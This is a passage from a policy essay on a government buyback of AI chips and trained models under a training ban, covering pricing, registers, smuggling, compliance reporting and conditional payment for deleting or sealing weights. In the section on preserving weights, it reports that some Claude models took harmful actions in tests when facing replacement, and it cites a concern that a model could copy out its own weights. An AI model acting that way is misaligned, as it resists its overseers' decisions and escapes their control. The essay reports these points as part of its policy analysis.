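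The B200 and H200 prices are the least certain. If the B200 sells for 58 percent above its launch price, Stoa's price of $44,000 implies a launch price of about $27,800. That is slightly less than Epoch AI's price for an H100 in 2024, so $44,000 may be too low. Barkr says an H200 can sell for twice as much as an H100 because it has more memory, but Stoa's H200 price is only 31 percent higher than its H100 price.

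An H100 loses $5,000 of its listed price when it turns three years old, which would cause disputes over delivery dates. Lowering the price in monthly steps would avoid this. Officials could take the chip's age from the maker's sales records, since owners would have a reason to report a later date. The schedule would also need a reduced price for broken chips, as the MIRI draft suggests.

### Unsold, ordered, leased and pledged chips

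For unsold stock, the choice between paying retail price, as in Australia's gun buyback, and paying cost, as in Canada's, matters much more for a chip maker than for a gun shop. If a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000, the government would pay $500 million for 50,000 unsold chips at cost and $2 billion at retail. The extra $1.5 billion would be profit on sales that had not happened. Paying retail would also encourage the maker to keep making chips until the deadline. Paying only production cost, and only for chips that existed on the day of the announcement, removes that incentive. Distributors could receive what they paid plus a small sum for storage and handling.

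A customer may have paid a deposit on chips that the maker has only partly finished. If the government compensated the customer for the full order and the maker for its stock, it would pay twice for the same chips. It could instead cancel the order by law, require the maker to refund the deposit, and pay the maker for the work already done. A customer that had paid a 20 percent deposit on 10,000 chips at $50,000 each would get back $100 million but nothing for the income it had hoped to earn. The government should pay nothing for orders signed after the announcement.

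Financial companies increasingly buy chips and lease them to AI developers. The leasing company, as the owner, should receive the listed price, and the law should end the lease on the day of surrender so that the developer doesn't owe rent for chips it no longer has. Some leases are in effect loans, because they let the developer buy the chips at the end for a token sum. In those cases the developer has already paid for much of the chips, so officials should treat the leasing company as a lender.

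**Pledged chips.** In 2023 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s, and other companies have since taken out similar loans. The government would normally pay the lender first. If a borrower owes $20,000 on a chip with a listed price of $26,000, the borrower keeps $6,000. Under the four-year write-off the chip brings only $15,000, so the lender takes all of it and the borrower still owes $5,000 but no longer has the chip to earn the money. A low price could bankrupt companies that were able to repay their loans before the ban. Barkr reports that lenders usually require fast repayment to keep the debt below the chip's market value, which gives some protection if the government pays a market price.

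**Chips acquired after the announcement.** Anxious owners may sell cheaply once they hear about the ban, and traders could then claim the full listed price. If the chips were already in the country, this moves money from the original owners to the traders without raising the government's bill. Publishing the prices on the day of the announcement would make such sales rare. Chips imported after the announcement are a more serious problem, because each one adds to both the bill and the number of chips to collect. Officials could register the serial numbers of chips that were in the country on the announcement date, and pay only the lawful owners of registered chips.

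### Flat prices, valuations and falling payments

The simplest scheme would pay a flat price for each H100-equivalent. At $26,000, it would overpay for efficient chips. By Epoch AI's figures, the same nominal capacity costs about $11,200 when bought as Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip. Buyers who expected such a scheme would order GB300s in advance and sell them to the government for more than twice what they paid. A flat price per chip would instead favor older chips, so owners with a choice would hand in their A100s and keep their B200s. A price schedule based on chip type and age would take longer to prepare but give owners less to exploit.

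A valuation process is useful for equipment with no listed price, such as a custom cooling system or a chip that a company designed for itself. If every large owner could also use it for ordinary H100s, most of the money would depend on disputes between experts, with owners citing advertised rents and officials citing transactions. Making the valuation binding, as New South Wales did in 1996, would discourage weak claims. Alternatively, each side could name a figure and the valuer would have to choose one of the two, which would give both sides a reason to avoid extreme numbers.

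As with Poland's fur farms, a payment that falls with delay has to fall by more each month than the owner earns by waiting. On the assumptions used above, an H100 rented at $2.74 an hour earns about $870 a month after costs, or 3.3 percent of its listed price, so a reduction of 4 percent a month would be enough. A B200 rented at $9.52 an hour earns about $4,100 a month, even if its running costs are twice the H100's. That is more than 9 percent of its listed price, so the same reduction would hardly speed up its surrender. If the law required owners to switch their chips off immediately, they would earn nothing by waiting, and a much smaller reduction would be enough.

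The reductions should stop once an owner has registered a chip and asked for a collection date, so that owners don't lose money when officials are slow. Very steep reductions could also push owners to dismantle a data centre before a court has ruled on the ban, which would repeat the mistake of Denmark's speed bonus for culling mink.

None of these methods could produce a price as high as the black market's. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports asking prices of up to $3.4 million for an eight-chip server, five to six times the American price. The draft schedule would pay $480,000 for a complete server less than a year old. Smugglers and middlemen would take much of the difference, but an owner could still receive far more than the government's offer. If the government raised its listed price to compete, it would have to pay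 every owner several times more, including those who would never have sold illegally. It would instead have to deter illegal sales with penalties and serial number checks.

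## Collecting chips and measuring compliance

To check serial numbers, officials need a list of the chips that exist. New Zealand's police had a list of only some of the guns that Parliament banned in 2019, and had to guess how many others there were.

### What New Zealand could count

Parliament passed the ban within four weeks of the March 2019 attack, in which a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Owners had from 20 June to 20 December to hand in their guns. They received 95, 70 or 25 percent of a base price, depending on the gun's condition.

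The police knew most about military-style semi-automatics, because owners had needed a special endorsement on their licence to have one. Police records listed 15,037 of these guns, according to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020). By February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009 of them, or 67 percent. Another 4,211 were still being processed, for example because the owner had applied to keep the gun, which brought the total to 95 percent of the recorded guns.

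These owners were unusually easy to reach because the police had their names and set out to contact them all. But the records were unreliable. At one point the police put the total as low as 13,175, and they asked some people for guns they had already surrendered.

Nobody had a record of the other banned guns. The police believed that New Zealanders owned about 1.2 million guns of all kinds and guessed that the ban covered 5 to 20 percent of them, or 60,000 to 240,000, so the compliance rate could have been anywhere from about 25 percent to nearly 100 percent. The lowest estimate of the number of banned guns, about 55,000, must have been too low, since owners surrendered or altered 61,332.

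Economists who reviewed the estimates had some confidence in the total number of guns but little in the banned share, partly because an owner could turn a lawful rifle into a banned one by attaching a larger magazine. The MIRI draft would create a similar problem because it allows small sets of chips but covers any set above 16 H100-equivalents.

The police were much better at tracking the guns they received. Most owners went to one of 605 local collection events, which typically needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors. Staff checked each gun for ammunition, valued it, photographed it and labelled it. A machine press then bent it in three places. If an owner disputed the price, the police kept the gun intact until the dispute was settled. Before shredding the guns, the police checked the storage crates against their computer records, and afterwards they searched the shredded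 metal for recognisable pieces. The auditors found no sign that any gun had gone missing.

Administering the buyback cost far more than planned. In March 2019 the New Zealand police estimated the cost at NZ$18 million by scaling down Australia's 1996 costs, before they knew what their computer system would cost. The estimate later rose to as much as NZ$35 million, or 29 percent of the NZ$120 million they expected to pay owners, compared with about 19 percent in Australia. New Zealand's figure leaves out the time of ordinary officers who helped at the collection events.

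The computer system also had a security failure in December 2019, when a contractor made an unauthorised change and a user opened the records of 436 gun owners. The police shut down public access and did not restore it. A list of where a country keeps its AI chips would interest thieves and foreign spies, so the government should tightly restrict access to it from the start.

### From the register to the loading dock

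A government should build its chip register before it announces what it will pay, so that it can recognise chips that people import to collect the payment. Owners also have less reason to hide chips from a reporting rule than from a ban. Some will guess that a ban is coming, but those who have already reported their chips cannot easily deny owning them later.

The register would need each chip's serial number, model, owner, operator and building. It should also show whether the holder uses the chip or has it for sale. New Zealand's gun buyback paid dealers only cost price for stock but more for guns they owned personally. About a fifth of dealers handed in guns as personal property at public events before the police blocked this, and the police largely had to rely on the dealers' word that these guns were their own.

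Single chips should be on the register too, even if surrender starts at 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. To give the same protection, a threshold of 16 would have to drop to about five after one year and two after two years, unless restrictions on research slowed this trend. The treaty draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would only have governments make a reasonable effort to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, without requiring formal registration.

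Officials would next compare the register with the sales records of chip makers, server builders and distributors. A similar comparison found a gap at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The gap of about 50,000 does not prove that anyone smuggled the chips, but investigators could use it to decide where to look.

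Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that data centres often left new servers in their boxes for weeks or months, and that Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look in all of them (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia then stopped selling to Megaspeed, though Huang said it had found no proof of smuggling there. He accepted that smugglers had taken servers with Nvidia chips into China, but blamed "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia's records may show only the first buyer, so the law would have to make owners report every resale.

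A boxed chip draws no power and sends no signals, so inspectors would have to open the boxes and read the serial numbers. They would also have to arrive without warning. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a current American bill requires only "periodic" audits, which could give owners time to move chips before a visit.

Under the MIRI draft, large data centres would stay in place, and inspectors would add tamper-proof cameras and devices that limit how much data can leave. Only clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move, and international inspectors would accompany all major transfers.

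Moving working chips is risky. A lorry with 1,000 H100s would carry about $26 million of equipment, which could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. If the government intends to destroy the chips, it should break them before they leave the building, as New Zealand's police did with guns. Chips that are going to a monitored site, or whose owners dispute the price, would need seals, an escort and a second count on arrival.

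Secure electronic locks might one day let officials control chips without moving them. The notes to the book's treaty draft cite an estimate that developing locks that could withstand a capable government would take two to five years. Fitting them to existing chips might take another one or two years, so a government that acted soon could not rely on the locks.

### Which data centres are easy to find

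The notes also rate how hard it would be to find data centres of different sizes. The table combines those ratings with the timetable from Scher and colleagues:

| H100-equivalents | Power for the chips alone | Time for 10²⁴ operations | How hard to find | Deadline for finding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | Under 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 1.2 days | Probably easy | Day 1 |
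| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Difficult below this size | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

Satellites can spot the largest sites by their buildings, power lines and waste heat. Sales records and interviews with people who build or maintain data centres should reveal most of the medium-sized ones. But 16 H100s use no more power than a home charger for an electric car. Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on payments, undercover operations and monitoring of the black market to find sets that small. These ratings of how well each method would work are all judgements, and nobody has tested them in a real search.

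Starting with the largest sites makes sense because they hold most of the chips and could break the training limit fastest. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, an appendix to the draft agreement allows two years, which seems more realistic than the 120 days in the main text.

The treaty notes acknowledge that a staged approach gives states more time to hide chips. Private owners could also use that time to hide theirs. Someone with 480 H100s could split them among 32 people, giving each person 15, and each set would look lawful. Scher and colleagues partly address this by requiring every owner above the threshold to report on the first day, so that only the search is staged. They would also send staff to the major data centres that day to stop anyone removing chips.

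### Checking where a chip is

Location checks could help keep a register accurate between inspections. A server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with proof of its identity, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The server then measures the round trip time. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow answer proves little about the chip's location, because the owner could have delayed it.

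Such a check could confirm that a chip is still in the right region, but not that it is in the right building. It cannot find a chip that is switched off or disconnected. It also does not show who is using the chip. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

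Nvidia already sells part of what a register would need. Its Fleet Intelligence service lists a customer's chips and checks their identity cryptographically. The company has also demonstrated software that estimates which country a chip is in, starting with its Blackwell generation, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. Smugglers will not use this software, because it is optional.

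The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make some form of checking compulsory. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips exported or transferred abroad. The department could choose location signals, inspections or other methods. In early December, lawmakers were still negotiating whether to include the bill in the annual defence bill, and Senator Tim Scott had just endorsed including it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

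The semiconductor industry's trade association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

The Chip Security Act would be of limited use for a buyback. It covers chips abroad, whereas a domestic scheme would mostly collect chips that never left the country. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the Act also says it must not be interpreted as requiring a remote off switch. Officials might learn that a chip had moved, but they would still have to physically collect it.

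Estimates of the cost of location verification differ. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that setting up a software system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. *Tracking AI Chips*, a later assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It favours combining location signals with physical inspections, and recommends that a single body keep track of where every chip should be, even after several resales. A buyback could use that body's records as its register.

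Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key and use it to make another device pass as that chip. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying chips by tiny differences in their hardware instead. The method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

### How many chips are already hidden

Smuggling into China provides the best evidence of how many chips can escape official control. By the end of 2025, indictments and press investigations had pointed to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents that had gone missing or been diverted towards China. Epoch AI estimates the real total at about 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A total of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 percent of the world's.

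Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. Scaling up the known cases to account for undiscovered ones gave about 530,000, and multiplying the number of sellers in China by their likely sales gave about 700,000. The rough agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses. The first assumes that about a quarter of the diverted computing power is discovered, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

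Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A government could compare its own trade records with its partners' in the same way before it sets a budget for hidden chips.

### Paying extra for hidden chips

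Krueger suggested a large mark-up for chips that the authorities have not accounted for. Whether a holder would accept it depends on the black-market price and the risk of getting caught. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price. Suppose someone has a hidden H100 that would bring $45,000 illegally, while the government's listed price is $26,000. If the police catch the holder, they take the chip and impose a penalty that the holder would pay $50,000 to avoid:

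| Chance of getting caught | Expected value of selling illegally | What would persuade the holder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $35,500 | A mark-up of more than $9,500 |
| 25 percent | $21,250 | The listed price |
| 50 percent | –$2,500 | An amnesty without payment |

Better enforcement can therefore replace a mark-up, and it does not reward people who hid their chips. These chances may be too high, because Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of 25 percent refers to computing power that is discovered, and many of the people involved may never face a penalty.

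A mark-up could also become very expensive. Paying an extra $10,000 for each of 5,000 hidden chips would cost $50 million. But if the owners of 100,000 lawful chips could pass theirs off as hidden, the cost would rise by another $1 billion. A register completed before the offer opens would prevent most of this. However, owners who expect the mark-up have a reason to stay off the register.

One argument for paying smugglers anyway is that some chips might come back from unmonitored data centres in China if the offer exceeded the price there. But the government would then be paying people who had broken its export laws, and chip makers could sell replacements to the same smugglers.

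New Zealand offered an amnesty without payment to people who had no gun licence or whose guns had already been illegal. Its police based this rule on lessons from Australia's 1996 scheme, which had paid for some illegal weapons. Nearly 9 percent of the guns they collected were handed in under this amnesty. Some people will evidently give up valuable property just to avoid prosecution, but nobody knows how many kept their guns. An amnesty would probably attract a smaller share of hidden AI chips, because the chips can earn their holders money every day.

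The fairest approach may be to treat holders according to how they got their chips. A small firm that bought chips lawfully and missed the registration deadline could still receive the listed price. Someone with smuggled or stolen chips could receive immunity in return for surrendering them and naming the supplier. That information may be worth more than the chips, because one exposed smuggler can lead investigators to many earlier sales.

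The government could also reward informants instead of chip holders. Scher and colleagues mention payments to whistleblowers, though they worry that countries may see this as paying their citizens to betray them. Undercover officers could also buy chips on the black market. They would have to pay black-market prices, but the government would not be advertising a mark-up to everyone else.

### Reporting the result honestly

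A government could mislead the public with accurate figures. New Zealand, for example, could have announced 95 percent compliance by counting only recorded guns and including pending cases. An honest report on a chip buyback would separate recorded chips from unrecorded ones, and completed cases from pending ones. It should also measure chips in H100-equivalents, because owners may hand in their oldest chips first.

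Here is an invented example:

| H100-equivalents | Recorded | Unrecorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In existence | 1,000,000 | 50,000 to 300,000 | 1,050,000 to 1,300,000 |
| Destroyed, disabled or monitored | 920,000 | 30,000 | 950,000 |
| Cases in progress | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 |
| Missing | 40,000 | 20,000 to 270,000 | 60,000 to 310,000 |
| Compliance rate | 92 percent | 10 to 60 percent | 73 to 90 percent |

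The compliance rate for all chips is between 73 and 90 percent, though a minister could claim 96 percent by adding the pending cases to the recorded chips and ignoring the rest.

Even that range may mislead, because the danger depends on how many chips are missing rather than on their share of the total, as Scher and colleagues point out. In the best case, the 60,000 missing H100-equivalents could form six clusters of 10,000, each of which could exceed the training limit in little more than a day. The report should therefore give the missing capacity and the largest amount missing from any one owner, since 40,000 chips missing from a single company are more worrying than the same number missing from thousands of small firms.

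Random inspections can narrow the range of estimates for how many clusters remain hidden. Suppose 20,000 buildings have enough power for a hidden cluster, and inspectors visit 300 of them at random without finding one. If 1 percent of the buildings had hidden clusters, inspectors would have only about a 5 percent chance of finding none. Officials could then be fairly confident that there were no more than about 200 hidden clusters, provided that inspectors would recognise one and owners had no warning. Ruling out the last few would take far more visits.

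Officials should publish their estimate of how many banned chips are unrecorded before collection starts, so that they cannot lower it later to make compliance look higher. New Zealand's Auditor-General could not say whether the country's gun buyback had been worth its cost, because nobody knew how many banned guns remained. The Auditor-General recommended that the police do more work to find out.

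### New chips replace the old ones

Even if every owner complied, a buyback would not reduce computing capacity for long if factories kept making chips. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. If that growth has been steady and few chips have left use, the world's total capacity also doubles every nine months. New chips would then replace the capacity lost in a buyback that removed half the world's total in a little over five months.

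A ban would slow this down by removing customers who wanted to train frontier models. But demand for chips to run existing models would remain, including from sellers with compensation to spend. A single supplier could already replace the chips collected in a large buyback. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, replacing the million recorded H100-equivalents in the example above would take less than seven weeks.

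A government that wants to limit capacity therefore also has to control production. Very few companies make the essential parts, according to the notes on production in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and most AI chips come from a type of production line that probably exists in only two or three of its plants. Two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips and memory as they leave these factories and follow them through packaging, testing and server assembly, so that each chip is on the register before its first sale.

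Counting new chips does not limit their number, however. The treaty draft would let production continue and rely on monitoring to prevent forbidden training. To hold total capacity steady, governments would also need a production quota, such as one that allowed a new H100-equivalent only when an old one left use. According to the notes, governments that could not prevent smuggling could ban new AI chips altogether, though they would also lose the chips' harmless uses. Inspectors would still have to visit chip factories to check that they made only other kinds.

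The treaty draft is stricter about the machines that make chips than about the chips, because a factory can keep producing for many years. A country might otherwise join the agreement, build its own chip industry and then leave.

The restrictions would also have to cover China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough fast memory. An agreement that excluded Huawei would leave a fairly small gap at first, but Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease as Chinese production grows through 2030.

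## Paying owners to give up models

Even with every chip registered, officials would still have to deal with the models that developers have already trained. A surrender scheme does not suit models, because a developer can hand over its weights and keep a copy.

A developer that deleted every copy of a model would still have the training data, the code and the staff who remember which experiments failed. It could use these to train a similar model, probably for less than the first one cost. If computing needs fall by two-thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, repeating a $90 million training run would cost about $30 million after one year and $10 million after two. Paying for deletion therefore makes little sense unless the government also limits training.

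Who holds the copies also matters. The law could end the contracts under which cloud companies and customers hold licensed copies. But people who downloaded open weights may have left no record of the download, and the developer cannot recall their copies.

### What the government could buy

A government could pay for four things other than a copy of the file:

| Purchase | What the government gets | How officials could check | How to tie payment to it |
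|---|---|---|---|
| Certified deletion | The known copies go out of use for good | Sworn statements, storage logs, staff interviews | Part on certification, the rest over several years |
| Sealed storage with a third party | The model goes out of use, but the government can restore it | Test the stored copy, then inspect seals and access logs | A yearly fee that stops if the owner breaks the terms |
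| A promise not to run or retrain the model | Some protection against hidden copies and retained know-how | Inspect monitored chips, try to buy access | Yearly payments, with repayment on breach |
| The unfinished training run | Training stops and the developer deletes its saved progress | Invoices and records of chip use | Documented spending, paid after deletion |

None of these checks can rule out a hidden copy, so the first three purchases work better together. A developer that deleted its weights but made no promise could lawfully use a copy it later claimed to have found.

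### Deletion orders without payment

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made companies delete models without paying them. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the practice to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected data from Facebook users. The FTC required the consultancy to delete the data and any algorithms that came from it.

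The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo app, set out the procedure in more detail. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to delete every model it had developed with its users' facial data, and required it to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The company had to file a compliance report a year later. FTC staff could demand records, interview employees who agreed to talk, and pose as customers. The order was to last 20 years.

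The order let Everalbum keep anything that a court or another law required it to preserve, until that duty ended. An AI developer in a lawsuit over its training data might have to preserve its models too, so a buyback law should say who holds those copies in the meantime.

Other companies may also have copies of a model. The FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete algorithms built with images from its facial recognition system, and to direct third parties to do the same. In a buyback, the government could withhold part of a developer's payment until the developer's cloud providers and licensed customers had also certified that they had deleted their copies.

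The most recent case concerns Clarifai, a facial recognition company that obtained nearly three million photos from the dating site OkCupid in 2014. *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, published by The Next Web, reports that the company certified to the FTC in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Clarifai did not disclose how long it had used the models, and nobody outside the company seems to know whether other models derived from them survive. After so many years, a sworn statement may be accurate about the company's own computers but not cover copies elsewhere.

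The FTC may now be using this remedy less. Neither its settlement with OkCupid nor its $10 million settlement with Disney required any deletion, according to Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*. They quote Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that people see such deletions as "the more extreme measures".

These cases are weak support for refusing to pay AI developers. The FTC acted against companies that had allegedly misused data, or against the products of that misuse, whereas a ban would cover models that developers had trained lawfully. The cases are more useful as a guide to procedure, though they involved much smaller models. LexBlog pointed out after the Everalbum order that a large company could absorb such a loss and rebuild its models within days or weeks. Rebuilding a frontier model would take longer and would be illegal under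 a limit on training.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, asked whether the Everalbum order destroyed the company's intellectual property or only one use of it. A buyback contract should settle this in advance. A developer that keeps its patents and code loses less than one that gives them up, and should be paid less.

### Keeping a sealed copy

Some developers have promised not to delete their models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of those it uses heavily in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic wants to be able to bring old models back, and mentions users who value them and researchers who study them. It also gives the more speculative reason that the models might have interests of their own. Its last reason is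 safety, because in tests using fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. In January 2026, Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process.

A deletion law would override this promise, but the promise might also lapse if a ban bankrupted a developer. The developer's creditors could then end up with the weights as one of the few assets left to sell. The law should therefore put the weights under official control before any bankruptcy case begins.

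Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, argues in *On model weight preservation* that if a model is dangerous enough to need an emergency shutdown, keeping its weights may be reckless, because someone could steal them or the model itself could copy them out.

Sealed storage would reduce this risk and still allow the model to be returned later. A third party could hold an encrypted copy on a machine with no network connection, and split the key between the developer, the government and itself so that none could open the file alone. Before sealing the copy, officials would run it and compare its answers with those of the public service, to check that the developer had handed over the right model. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the file to detect any later change.

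Storing a model should cost the government less than deleting it, because the owner might get the model back. But a stored model could be stolen, so storage makes most sense for models that a government expects to permit again or needs for safety research. Deletion is safer for a model that nobody should ever run.

### Promises and unfinished training runs

In June 2026 the US government restricted two models without buying anything. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, including those who work for Anthropic, according to DW. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after working with the company on security concerns, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, Fortune (2026) reported. A government can enforce such a restriction fairly easily when customers reach a model only through its developer, because officials can check by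 trying to log in. Secret use inside the company is much harder to detect, and a developer that still has the weights can resume service almost immediately.

An unfinished training run has no customers, but its half-trained weights can be dangerous. Developers save these weights regularly so that they can resume training after a fault. Someone who obtained a copy saved 90 percent of the way through a 10²⁵-operation run would need only another 10²⁴ operations to finish the training, which 1,000 H100s could do in 12 days. Officials should therefore insist on deleting or sealing these copies.

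The payment could cover what the developer had spent on the training run by the day of the announcement. For example, renting 20,000 H100s for 60 days at $2.74 per chip-hour would cost about $79 million. If the developer owned the chips and was already receiving the listed price for them, the government should pay only for electricity, space and staff, or about $29 million at $1 per chip-hour. Otherwise it would pay for part of the chips' value twice.

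### Making the payment conditional

A developer that has received all its money has no financial reason to keep its promise. The table shows what it would lose under different terms if officials discovered a secret copy, assuming a total price of $100 million:

| Payment terms | Loss if discovered after year 2 | Loss if discovered after year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at the start | $0 | $0 |
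| Ten yearly instalments that stop on breach | $80 million | $20 million |
| Half at the start, half after ten years | $50 million | $50 million |
| Ten yearly instalments, with full repayment on breach | $100 million | $100 million |

Holding back part of the compensation is safer than relying on repayment. Repayment looks best in theory, but a company whose main business has become illegal may have no money left to repay. Tobacco quota owners could sell their remaining instalments to a bank, but AI developers should not have that right, because a developer that had sold them would no longer lose anything by cheating.

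Even making owners repay the full price of a model may not deter them from keeping a secret copy. If the copy would earn its owner $60 million and officials have a 30 percent chance of discovering it, the owner would have to lose $200 million, twice the price of the model, on discovery for cheating not to be worthwhile. Criminal penalties for executives and rewards for employees who report hidden copies would have to supply the rest of the deterrent.

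The contract should also cover publication of the weights. In October 2026, fans of OpenAI's retired GPT-4o were asking the company to release the model's weights, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). A developer that released a model's weights shortly before a ban would please its users and make any later deletion pointless. The government should pay nothing for a model whose weights the developer publishes after the announcement, and should recover any payment already made if the developer publishes the weights later.

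### How long a model earns money

To pay for lost income, officials would need to know how long the model would otherwise have stayed in use. Developers replace their models quickly:

| Model | Release | End of service | Length of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| GPT-4o, first version for software developers | May 2024 | October 2026 | 29 months |
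| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |

Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) gives the planned end dates for o3 and GPT-5, and oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）* gives the one for Sonnet 4.5. Five models are a small sample, but they suggest that a new model can be sold for one to two years. Its most profitable period is probably shorter, since many customers move to a better model before the old one shuts down.

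A ban on training would change this pattern. If developers could keep selling existing models but not train successors, those models would stay competitive for longer, and their owners might gain from the ban, as the remaining trawler owners did when their competitors left. A government that later withdrew these models should not pay owners for the extra years, which only its own ban would have created.

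### Three prices for one model

DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model from January 2025, is a useful example because the company published figures for both the model's cost and its income, which developers seldom do for a single model. The figures are old, and R1 is small by the standards of late 2026. A government could not have ended R1's use by paying DeepSeek, since anyone could download the model, but the same calculation would work for a private model.

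DeepSeek estimated that the chip time for the final training run of V3, the model R1 is built on, cost $5.6 million, and that the additional training for R1 cost about $0.3 million. Both figures assume that each chip rents for $2 an hour. The V3 figure leaves out staff, data and earlier experiments, which may have cost much more than the final run.

DeepSeek calculated that its service would have brought in $562,000 on one day in late February 2025 if every user had paid R1's full price. The chips cost $87,000 to run that day. DeepSeek said its real income was much lower, because its app was free and V3 was cheaper than R1. The table therefore also shows the result if revenue was a quarter of the theoretical figure. The table assumes R1 had 13 months left, which would have given it the same length of service as Claude Sonnet 4.5.

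| Method | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | $5.6 million + $0.3 million | $5.9 million |
| Lost income at full theoretical revenue | ($562,000 − $87,000) × 395 days | $188 million |
| Lost income at a quarter of that revenue | ($140,500 − $87,000) × 395 days | $21 million |
| Flat sum for computation | 4 × $560,000 | $2.2 million |

The flat sum is $560,000 for every 10²⁴ operations, which is what the necessary H100s would cost at $2 an hour if they ran as fast as Scher and colleagues assume. They estimate that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The payment for R1 would be less than half its training cost because DeepSeek's chips ran more slowly than the assumed speed.

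The highest price is about 85 times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from the income estimates, which are also the least certain. DeepSeek replaced R1 in its own service in August 2025, less than six months after it published the revenue figure. If the estimates assume that shorter life, the two income figures fall to about $83 million and $9 million.

Lost income is still the best basis for a private model that is already on sale, because the ban doesn't change what the owner spent on training, and the owner may have already earned that money back. Officials could reduce the guesswork by using audited income from before the reference date and assuming the same remaining life for every model of a given age, much as the Dutch formula allowed every mink farm three years. They should also deduct income that the owner can keep by moving customers to a legal model.

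Paying owners based on training cost suits unfinished runs and unreleased models, which have no sales to measure, but training cost needs a strict definition. If developers could include all their earlier research, they might claim the cost of the same failed experiments for several models.

A flat sum is the easiest to administer but has little to do with what owners lose. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so OpenAI would receive $2.8 million for it, more than DeepSeek would for R1. Yet OpenAI gives the model away and could not withdraw it. A flat sum also rewards inefficient training, and a developer that expected a buyback could use extra computation on a worthless model to increase its payment. It would work best as a modest fallback for owners without usable financial accounts.

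### Open weights already in use

A government should not pay people to delete open weights, because anyone could download a new copy just to claim the money. But it could pay companies to replace open models in their products. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees described how far Chinese open-weight models had spread through American business.

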